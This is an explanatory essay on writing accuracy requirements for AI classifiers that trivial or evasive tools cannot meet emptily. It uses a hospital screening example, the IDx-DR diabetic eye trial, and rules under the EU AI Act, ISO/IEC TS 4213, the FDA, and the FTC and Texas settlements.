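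## How to write a requirement that is hard to meet emptily

A buyer has the most control over an acceptance test before anyone has run it. Once the results are in, each side can see which reading of a vague clause favours it. The ten steps below settle the open points in advance, using the example of the hospital screening 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

1. Name the decision and who bears each error. The hospital will use the tool to decide who gets a follow-up blood test. An ill patient whom the tool misses gets a late diagnosis. A healthy patient whom it flags loses a morning and has a worrying week, and the clinic loses an appointment. After asking doctors and patients, the hospital decides that one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms.

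2. Choose the metrics from those costs. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, point to net benefit, a measure that puts the good and the harm done by a test on one scale. For the hospital, it is the number of ill patients found minus one fiftieth of the false alarms. The working tool scores 80 − 198/50, or about 76. Always answering "healthy" scores 0, and flagging everyone scores −98.

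3. Fix the population, the prevalence and the threshold. The test patients come from general screening, where about 1% are ill, and the supplier sets the threshold before the test. Other settings can matter as much. In a live face search, a longer watchlist gives more chances of a false match, so the National Physical Laboratory tested one system at three thresholds on lists of 1,800 and 18,000 faces. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and 63. The summary does not extend that finding to the third threshold, 50.

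4. Set minimum values for subgroups and dangerous cases. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *Developing AI Products Part 3*, recommends defining the slices of data that raise concern and specifying a level of performance for each. The hospital names patients under 40 and a fast-growing form of the illness.

5. State the coverage, and what happens to everyone else. The tool must give a result for at least 98% of patients. A patient without a result counts as a miss if ill and as a false alarm if healthy. Under this rule, the version of the tool that declined to answer for 500 patients has a recall of 55%, so declining hard cases no longer improves the score.

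6. Name the trivial baseline and the current practice to beat. Suppose the hospital's doctors now find 55 of the 100 ill patients and refer 150 healthy ones, for a net benefit of 52. The tool at its stricter threshold finds 50 and wrongly flags 40, so it scores 49. It would meet the original 99% accuracy requirement and still do worse than the doctors.

7. Require a confidence bound. The supplier has to show that the true value probably exceeds the minimum, which takes a better result than merely reaching it in one test.

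8. Reserve untouched test data. An outside laboratory holds the test patients' data and runs the tool once. If the supplier changes the tool after seeing the results, the next test needs new patients.

9. Add a trial in use. For six months, the hospital counts how many ill patients start treatment, since an alarm that nobody follows up helps no one. Some studies of eye screening have measured this kind of outcome. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as the comparison group.

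10. Set conditions for monitoring and withdrawal. The hospital checks the alarm rate and coverage every month, because neither requires a confirmed diagnosis. It also searches later medical records for illnesses that the tool missed, and suspends the tool if it found fewer than 70 of the latest 100 ill patients. A tool with a true recall of 80% would fall below that level less than 1% of the time, and one whose recall had slipped to 60% would do so about 97% of the time. But 100 ill patients take a year to accumulate if the hospital screens 10,000 people a year, so the monthly checks matter.

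### The hospital's contract, rewritten

The new contract replaces "at least 99% accurate" with a test and a list of minimums. The supplier locks the tool and its threshold. The outside laboratory then runs the tool on 10,000 consecutive screening patients, all of whom get the blood test regardless of the tool's result. The lower 95% confidence bounds for recall and specificity must each exceed the required minimum.

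Suppose 20 of the 100 ill patients are under 40 and 10 have the fast-growing form. The working tool finds 16 of the 20 patients under 40 and all 10 with the fast-growing form.

| Clause | Always "healthy" | Working tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 70% | Fails (0 of 100) | Passes (80 of 100, lower bound 72%) |
| Specificity above 97.5% | Passes (100%) | Passes (98%, lower bound 97.8%) |
| Recall above 70% at 40 and over | Fails (0 of 80) | Passes (64 of 80, lower bound 71%) |
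| Recall above 70% under 40 | Fails (0 of 20) | Unproven (16 of 20, lower bound 60%) |
| Recall above 95% for the fast-growing form | Fails (0 of 10) | Unproven (10 of 10, lower bound 74%) |
| Coverage of at least 98% | Passes (100%) | Passes (100%) |
| Net benefit above 52 | Fails (0) | Passes (76) |

The always-healthy rule, the only tool that met the old contract, now fails five of the seven clauses. A tool that flagged everyone would fail on specificity. The net benefit clause hardly needs a separate test, because a tool that barely met the first two minimums would still score 65.

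The working tool does not pass either, because the test included too few ill patients under 40 and too few cases of the fast-growing form to show that it meets the requirement. It found the same share of ill patients under 40 as over 40, and every case of the fast-growing form. With only 20 ill patients under 40, a tool must find at least 18 to clear the 70% minimum, and a tool with a true recall of 80% would do that about one time in five. For that tool to have a 90% chance of passing, the test would need roughly 160 ill patients under 40, which means screening about 80,000 people of all ages. To meet the clause on the fast-growing form, a tool must be tested on at least 59 cases without missing any, which means screening about 59,000 people.

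With 100 ill patients, even meeting the clause on overall recall depends partly on chance. The tool has to find 78 of them, and a tool with a true recall of 80% would fall short about a quarter of the time.

The hospital could look for more ill patients in specialist clinics, but patients who are already diagnosed tend to have more advanced illness, which may be easier to detect. It could also accept the tool only for patients over 40. The tool's ability to detect the fast-growing form would still be unproven, so doctors would have to check the patients it cleared during the trial in use. The worst choice would be to lower the two minimums until the available patients sufficed, because the hospital based them on the harm of a missed case, which has not changed.

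### The trial behind the first autonomous diagnostic

The trial of IDx-DR followed many of these steps. IDx-DR is an AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. From two photographs of each eye, it reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

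*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, enrolled at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same eyes, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote.

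The company, IDx, paid for the trial, and its staff helped design it with advice from the FDA. An outside firm protected the results by locking the software before the trial and denying IDx access to the system, images and results until the data were final. To succeed, the system had to pass on both recall and specificity.

| | Performance threshold | Value the test had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
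|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its thresholds for recall and specificity, and the point estimates did. But the researchers formally tested only whether recall was above 75%. They assumed a recall of 85% to calculate how many patients they needed. The confidence interval for recall extends below 85%, so the trial did not prove that recall exceeds that value. Proving it at the same level of confidence would have required the system to find about 179 of the 198 patients with the disease, and it found 173. The trial did show with confidence that specificity exceeds its threshold.

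A later competitor, AEYE-DS, faced a clearer requirement. Its lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for recall and 87% for specificity, according to FDA records republished by Innolitics. IDx-DR's lower bound for recall in 2018 was 81.8%, which would have just missed the recall threshold.

The trial handled missing results more openly than most. The system gave no result for 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, so its coverage was 96.1%. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting them as misses would lower recall to 83%, and counting them as referrals would raise it to 88%. The FDA's summary, republished in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, therefore tells clinics to retest or refer these patients at once. Another 40 patients had no reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated recall as if the system had been wrong about all 40, which lowered it to 80.7%, with the interval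 still above 75%.

Of the participants who completed the trial's procedures, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) and 34 of 557 White participants (6%) were left out of the main analysis because either the system gave no result or the reference diagnosis was missing. The paper reports that included and excluded patients did not differ significantly by race, but a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.1%. A coverage requirement for each group would have drawn attention to the gap.

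The evidence on dangerous cases was encouraging but came from few patients. The system flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. It also flagged 16 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, a rate with a confidence interval of 60% to 97%.

To get enough ill patients, the researchers recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial, and corrected the specificity for this. They did not test ophthalmologists on the same patients. Earlier studies using the same standard had measured ophthalmologists' recall at 33%, 34% and 73%, so the system probably did better than an ordinary examination, but a direct comparison would have been stronger evidence. The trial also could not show whether patients kept their sight. A nearly identical version of the system had reached a recall of 97% on a laboratory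 dataset, so the trial did show what a laboratory test can miss.

### How the system has done since

Coverage has usually been lower outside the trial:

| Setting | Patients or exams | Share with a result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 trial | 852 | 96% |
| Routine practice, 2021–2023 | 1,350 | 85% |
| AI cameras in 20 clinics around Boston | just over 4,000 | 72% |
| German diabetes hospital, 2020–2021 | 875 | 63% |

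The second row comes from *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, whose accuracy figures exclude the 209 patients who received no result. Among the rest, two specialists agreed with all 795 of the system's all-clears. The Boston figure comes from a conference talk that Bonavitacola (2026) reports in *AAO 2026*. Bonavitacola doesn't clearly name the product, so the figure may be for a different system.

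The German figure comes from Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. To imitate a busy clinic, they allowed no eye drops to widen the pupils and no second attempt after the software rejected a picture. In the trial, staff could try again and use drops, and 24% of patients needed the drops. Only 65% of the trial's patients had good enough pictures at the first attempt, close to the German 63%. The patients also differed, since the German hospital included children and people with known eye disease, but retakes and drops probably explain much of the gap. A coverage requirement should therefore specify how many attempts are allowed and whether staff may use drops.

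Accuracy has also varied. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with a competitor, RetCAD, on pictures of 758 Polish patients that both systems had accepted. IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed a referral and wrongly flagged 191 others, for a specificity of 69%. RetCAD found 127 and wrongly flagged 32. IDx-DR therefore found 14 more patients but raised 159 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 11 false alarms. IDx-DR would have failed the 2018 trial with a specificity of 69%, although the two studies did not use all the same cameras, graders and definitions.

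The definition of a correct answer can greatly change a system's score. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the system's recall was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The same answers could therefore meet or miss a requirement for "85% recall" that did not name the standard.

The FDA cleared a later version of the product, 2.3, in 2022. The evidence Innolitics lists for it is a retrospective study on data from the original trial, with a recall of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the data allows a direct comparison with the old version, but the data are no longer unseen test data once developers have seen the results. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the company ran at eight sites in 2023, with publicly registered endpoints, for a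 newer version with a handheld camera.

A system can meet its requirement and still do little for public health if clinics do not use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had AI-based eye screening between 2019 and 2023.

### What published methods make the writer specify

Several published methods cover parts of the procedure. Metrics Reloaded, which Maier-Hein and colleagues developed with a consortium of 73 experts, helps researchers choose metrics for image analysis. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method that helps engineers argue that a machine learning component is safe. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) derives requirements for machine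 vision from what people can still recognise.

| Method | What the writer has to specify | What the writer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics Reloaded | The kind of problem, how common each class is, whether some errors are worse, how reliable the reference answers are | The minimum value of each metric |
| AMLAS | The hazards, the operating conditions, and the performance and robustness that keep each hazard under control | Which metric and minimum express "safe enough" |
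| Human-based vision requirements | The changes to an image that the system must withstand, and the point at which people stop recognising what it shows | How to weigh errors, and what to do where people fail too |

Metrics Reloaded starts with a "problem fingerprint", a list of the problem's properties that the user fills in before seeing any metrics. If mistaking some classes for each other is worse than mistaking others, the framework generally recommends expected cost. It also recommends using several metrics from different families, because each metric misses some kinds of failure. This advice rests on expert agreement, and Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another.

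AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, starts with what could go wrong in the whole system. If a car must notice pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, engineers derive the requirements for its vision component from the hazard. AMLAS also notes that mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 mph is less dangerous than mistaking it for 70 mph. It requires separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and warns that relying too much on a single measure produces systems that meet their criteria but behave in unintended ways.

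An example in the AMLAS guidance requires a component to identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If people appear in fewer than 7% of the pictures, a component that always reports "nobody there" meets this requirement. The example is only an illustration, and the fault should come to light in a full AMLAS safety case, which requires 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the whole process for a pedestrian emergency braking system.

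Requirements based on human ability help decide how much fog, blur or darkness a system should tolerate. If people can still recognise a pedestrian in a foggy picture, the system should too. A buyer can explain the basis for this minimum to the public. But a system that always answers "nobody there" would meet a rule that only demands the same answer before and after adding fog, so the rule must also require the answer to be correct. Where people fail, for instance on a dark road, human ability may be too low a standard for a car with better sensors.

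Newer work puts more weight on testing the finished system, as TÜV AUSTRIA's 2025 audit catalogue does with its statistical test. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, argue that developers should borrow from how medicine turns a molecule into a treatment. Doctors often do not know how a drug works, and medicine manages that uncertainty with methods such as randomised trials. The same reasoning supports a trial in use for a tool that nobody can fully explain. However, the argument is philosophical and does not provide a minimum value to put in a requirement.

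### One number or several

Ng also advises organisations to define a single evaluation metric for each machine learning project, because it makes progress easier to measure (cited in Vogelsang and Borg). A development team may compare dozens of versions of a model. With a single metric, the team can rank them without having to decide each time whether better recall matters more than better specificity.

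Contracts are another reason to keep the number of metrics small. Among 20 metrics, at least one will nearly always have improved and another got worse, so the supplier can claim success and a buyer who wants to get out can claim failure. Each extra clause also makes a good tool more likely to fail by chance. A tool with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent clauses has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

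In his letter *Developing AI Products Part 3*, Ng observes that engineers find it convenient to optimise a single metric, but that practical specifications often need several. Another letter, *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, describes engineers who keep replying "It did well on the test set!" to a product manager whose application does not work. Ng adds that giving important cases more weight in the average should solve the problem in theory but does not always work in practice.

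The usual compromise is to optimise one metric and set minimums for the others. The hospital's supplier could remove any version that misses a minimum, then rank the rest by net benefit. During development it can use the observed figures and leave the confidence bounds for the acceptance test.

| Version | Ill patients found | False alarms | Ill patients found under 40 | Net benefit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
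| A | 80 | 198 | 16 of 20 | 76 | Meets all the minimums |
| B | 88 | 350 | 17 of 20 | 81 | Specificity too low (96.5%) |
| C | 84 | 200 | 10 of 20 | 80 | Recall under 40 too low (50%) |

The supplier would choose A, which has the lowest net benefit of the three. The hospital intended C to be rejected, because the under-40 minimum exists to stop a gain for older patients from offsetting a loss among younger ones.

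Rejecting B is harder to defend. B finds eight more ill patients than A but raises 152 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient found. The hospital had decided that a miss was as bad as 50 false alarms, so B is better by that standard. The specificity minimum therefore needs some other justification, such as a clinic that can fit in only about 300 follow-up appointments, since B would need 438. If the clinic could add appointments, the hospital should relax the minimum.

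Clauses set separately will conflict in this way, so the contract needs to rank them and name a person who can apply the ranking. The hospital might rule that nobody can waive the minimums for the fast-growing form and for patients under 40, but that the head of the clinic can relax the specificity minimum if there is room for more appointments. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to write down such trade-offs and the reasons for them. From a reason such as "the clinic has 300 appointments", a later reader can also tell when the clause has become obsolete.

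If the hospital has set the specificity minimum too high, it should correct it before the acceptance test. If it lowers the minimum after seeing that its preferred supplier scored 96.5%, the confidence bound no longer holds at its stated level, and the supplier should have to pass again on new patients. When no version meets every minimum, the hospital can keep its current practice, which finds 55 of the 100 ill patients, until one does.

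## What law, standards and contracts require of accuracy claims

The hospital can write any minimums it likes into its own contract. Its supplier must also follow outside rules on what to measure, disclose and advertise, but few of them set a minimum figure. Most let the supplier choose the metric and then hold the supplier to what it has chosen or claimed.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in the European Union

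Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, for example in education, law enforcement or public services. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as an MRI scanner. The hospital's screening tool would probably fall into this second group, as a medical device.

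Accuracy here does not mean the share of right answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission, when it asked for technical standards, defined it as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Act names no metric and no minimum. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, chooses both, and has to:

- test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds defined in advance (Article 9)
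- use test data that represent the intended use well enough (Article 10)
- list and justify the metrics in its technical documentation, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people (Annex IV)
- declare the metrics and the levels of accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15)

A supplier of the always-healthy rule would have to explain in writing why plain accuracy suits a tool meant to find ill people. It would struggle to do so, which makes this requirement the part of the Act most likely to expose a meaningless 99% accuracy figure. The duty to report results by group would help less. The tool that missed every ill patient under 40 was still 99% accurate for that age group, so reporting accuracy by age would not reveal the failure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Act explicitly requires results by group but not separate metrics, so a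 provider could also report one combined score that hides which errors the system makes.

The buyer may not see the justification of the metrics, which is the most useful part, because it belongs in the technical documentation that the provider keeps for authorities and assessors. The buyer does receive the instructions for use, but these need to cover performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A hospital that wants the justification or the group performance figures should ask for them in the contract.

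Most providers may assess their own compliance, though a medical device of this kind would go to an outside assessor. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that urges providers to keep performance information free of "misleading statements", but recitals do not themselves create duties.

Measuring performance by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it to find and correct bias. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extended this permission to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, where strictly necessary. A hospital could rely on this permission to check a tool it had bought. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary,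 says the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

### A later start and a missing standard

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The same amending law postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

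The duties do not apply to a system already on the market by its compliance date unless its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission can also limit particular duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, so medical device law may end up setting the accuracy rule for some medical devices.

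The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act's standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

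They have published one so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces this standard, which is on quality management. Digital Policy Alert records it as applicable from 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises its work rather than how well its system must perform.

The accuracy standard is much further behind. The standards bodies had planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed transparency as the subject of that part. Accuracy now has a separate fourth part, and the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. The standard is therefore very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

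The *AI trustworthiness framework* will probably not settle what "appropriate" means either. StandICT.eu's page on the framework describes its content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect such standards to tell providers which procedures to follow but let them choose which errors are acceptable. They also doubt that the more specific documents in preparation, including one on evaluating computer vision, will settle that choice.

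### What the international standard asks testers to report

In 2022, ISO and IEC, two global standards bodies, published TS 4213, a technical specification on measuring classifiers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), India's identical edition, warns that reporting accuracy alone can be inappropriate when one class dominates the data.

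The specification's firmest rules require testers to use the same test data for every model they compare, with no overlap between that data and the training data. It also warns against putting recordings of the same speaker in both the training and test sets, and against cues such as picture resolution that can give away the right answer.

The specification also recommends that testers report the size and composition of the test data, how they established the right answers, and the counts of correct and incorrect classifications at representative thresholds. A buyer could use those counts to calculate recall, specificity and precision, which would expose the always-healthy rule. The specification also recommends that testers state whether they tested for statistical significance.

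The choice of metric "depends on the use case and domain constraints", so the user makes it, along with the choice of any minimum. An example in the specification's annex shows how much can turn on this. A classifier sorts 4,964 cases into three classes:

| Class | Cases | Classified correctly | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 436 | 400 | 91.7% |
| B | 4,305 | 3,800 | 88.3% |
| C | 223 | 65 | 29.1% |
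| All | 4,964 | 4,265 | 85.9% |

The annex uses these figures to show how a large class dominates an average. On the same figures, a trivial baseline that always answers "B" would be right in 4,305 cases, or 86.7%, which is more often than the classifier.

The annex also gives an accuracy of 90.6% for the same results, calculated by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question and averaging the three accuracies. When the classifier mistakes a C for a B, it gets "is it B?" and "is it C?" wrong, but its answer to "is it A?" still counts as correct. A supplier could therefore pass or fail a contract's "90% accuracy" requirement with the same 4,964 answers, depending on which calculation is used.

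In 2026, ISO sent its members a draft of *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* for comment. The new document will replace the 2022 one and extend it to systems that predict quantities, group similar cases or make recommendations.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews evidence of performance before many medical devices can go on sale, so expert reviewers can challenge a company's choice of a flattering metric. Its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* recommends reporting recall and specificity, with confidence intervals, when a study has a suitable reference diagnosis. It also advises companies not to leave equivocal results out of the calculation. This advice applies directly to a supplier whose tool returns "no result" for its 500 hardest patients and who reports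 accuracy only on the others.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that companies test on data that represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, and describe the device's performance and limitations to users. Companies propose their own metrics and success criteria. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the agency by other means.

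Before that draft, the public information on most devices lacked data by sex or age group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public information on 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). Of those, 145 gave sex-specific data and 117 addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all the devices. Companies may have given the FDA analyses that the public summaries omit. But a hospital choosing between devices usually has only the summaries, and most of those would not have shown whether the device works equally well for women and men.

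### Two companies and their figures

Laws against deceptive advertising apply to a company's accuracy figures whether or not its product is high-risk. Workado, an American company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

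The FTC blamed a mismatch between the tool's training and its use. Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, its model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. A requirement that specified which kinds of text the tool had to classify would have exposed the problem before anyone bought it.

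The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025, and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time, though the order does not prescribe a metric. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports.

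Accuracy claims must be supported by evidence and must not mislead, and both requirements matter. A supplier of the always-healthy rule would have strong evidence that it is 99% accurate, so requiring evidence alone would not stop the claim. A regulator would have to argue that the figure, though true, misleads buyers about what the tool can do.

The other case involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented the rate accurately.

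Under the settlement, announced in September 2024, Pieces must either explain what any metric it advertises for its generative AI means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

The definition matters because someone has to decide which hallucinations are "severe", and the method matters because the claim is so hard to prove. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations, each checked against the patient's record. If software does the checking, the measured rate also depends on how many hallucinations it misses. A hospital given only the figure, without the method, had no basis for asking about any of this.

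The two settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and no court ruled in either case on what an accuracy claim has to include. Both settlements came after the products were on sale.

### What public buyers put in their contracts

A public body can demand the evidence before it buys, but few seem to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of their provisions as standard boilerplate, and finds that 5.3% address transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. Because these are percentages of provisions, a single good clause in a long contract would barely change them, and they don't show how many contracts have no such clause. But the report also describes agencies that may not ask about bias testing or access to training data, and some of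 the contracts run for a decade or more.

It recommends three changes to state governments:

- standard clauses on responsible AI, in line with NIST's risk management framework
- closer review of riskier purchases, as San José and Colorado already practise
- a fact sheet about each system, which the supplier must provide to win or renew a contract

A fact sheet could reveal a missing metric or an untested group, much as the EU's technical documentation should. Standard clauses are riskier, because a mistake in one is repeated in every contract that uses it. States often use contracts that another state has negotiated, which saves work but commits many buyers to the same terms. New York's ShotSpotter contract had an exact formula and financial penalties, but the formula rewarded false alerts. A standard clause should therefore require each buyer to specify the metric, the population and the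 minimum.

Buyers of AI agents also often have no suitable test to put in the contract. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) drew up six criteria from research on public administration. A benchmark should consist of meaningful, realistic tasks that are linked into whole processes and that come from the public sector or are subject to its rules. Its results should include cost and fairness as well as a success rate. They used a language model, whose judgements experts had validated, to check 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks against these criteria, and found none that met them all. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the range of metrics.

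"None meets all six" is a strict test, and Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately set aside whether such a benchmark is feasible. One that met four might still be quite useful to a buyer. But they have practical reasons for wanting benchmarks to cover whole processes. If a benefits claim takes five steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it handles only about 77% of claims without an error, assuming the steps are independent. Scoring the steps separately would give 95%. Rystrøm and colleagues also cite research on the failures of automated benefits systems in the Netherlands and Michigan, which found that attention had gone to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

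### Should the law fix a number?

Across these instruments, the company usually makes the choices that decide what a figure means:

| Instrument | Who chooses the metric | Who sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, who must justify it | The provider, subject to challenge by assessors and authorities |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | The user of the document | The user of the document |
| FDA review | The company, usually with advice from the FDA | The company proposes it and the FDA can reject it |
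| Workado and Pieces settlements | The company | Nobody, but the company must support or explain its claims |
| Public contract | The buyer and the supplier | The buyer and the supplier |

A fixed legal minimum would make products easier to compare. At present, one supplier could declare a balanced accuracy of 89% for the hospital's working tool and another could declare an accuracy of 97.8% for the same tool, and a buyer would naturally prefer the second. A fixed minimum would also be easier to enforce than a requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An inspector can check whether a system reached 85% recall, but a company can hire experts to argue that its accuracy was appropriate.

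Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that the uses covered by the AI Act are too varied for uniform thresholds to work. Even for a single diagnostic tool, a sensible minimum accuracy depends on how common the illness is where the tool is used. Legislators would also have to raise a statutory minimum as systems improved, and until they did, suppliers would have little legal reason to exceed it.

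Suppliers will adjust their thresholds to clear a fixed number, but if they choose their own metric, they can pick whichever one makes their system look best. Gaming is therefore a weaker objection to a fixed number than it seems. The case against a single number for all high-risk AI is strong mainly because the uses vary so much, so it is much weaker for a narrow type of product.

US law already has a rule of that narrower kind. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the diabetic eye disease system, it created a category for retinal diagnostic software. Companies in that category must measure recall, specificity, and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. They must also test the device under the conditions in which clinics will use it. The rule sets no minimum for these figures, so the FDA can still ask more of a later product, but every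 company has to produce all four.

Such a rule depends on an agreed reference diagnosis and a test that resembles ordinary use. Regulators could write similar rules for other diagnostic tools fairly soon, but somebody would have to build the test before they could write one for an agent that handles benefits claims.
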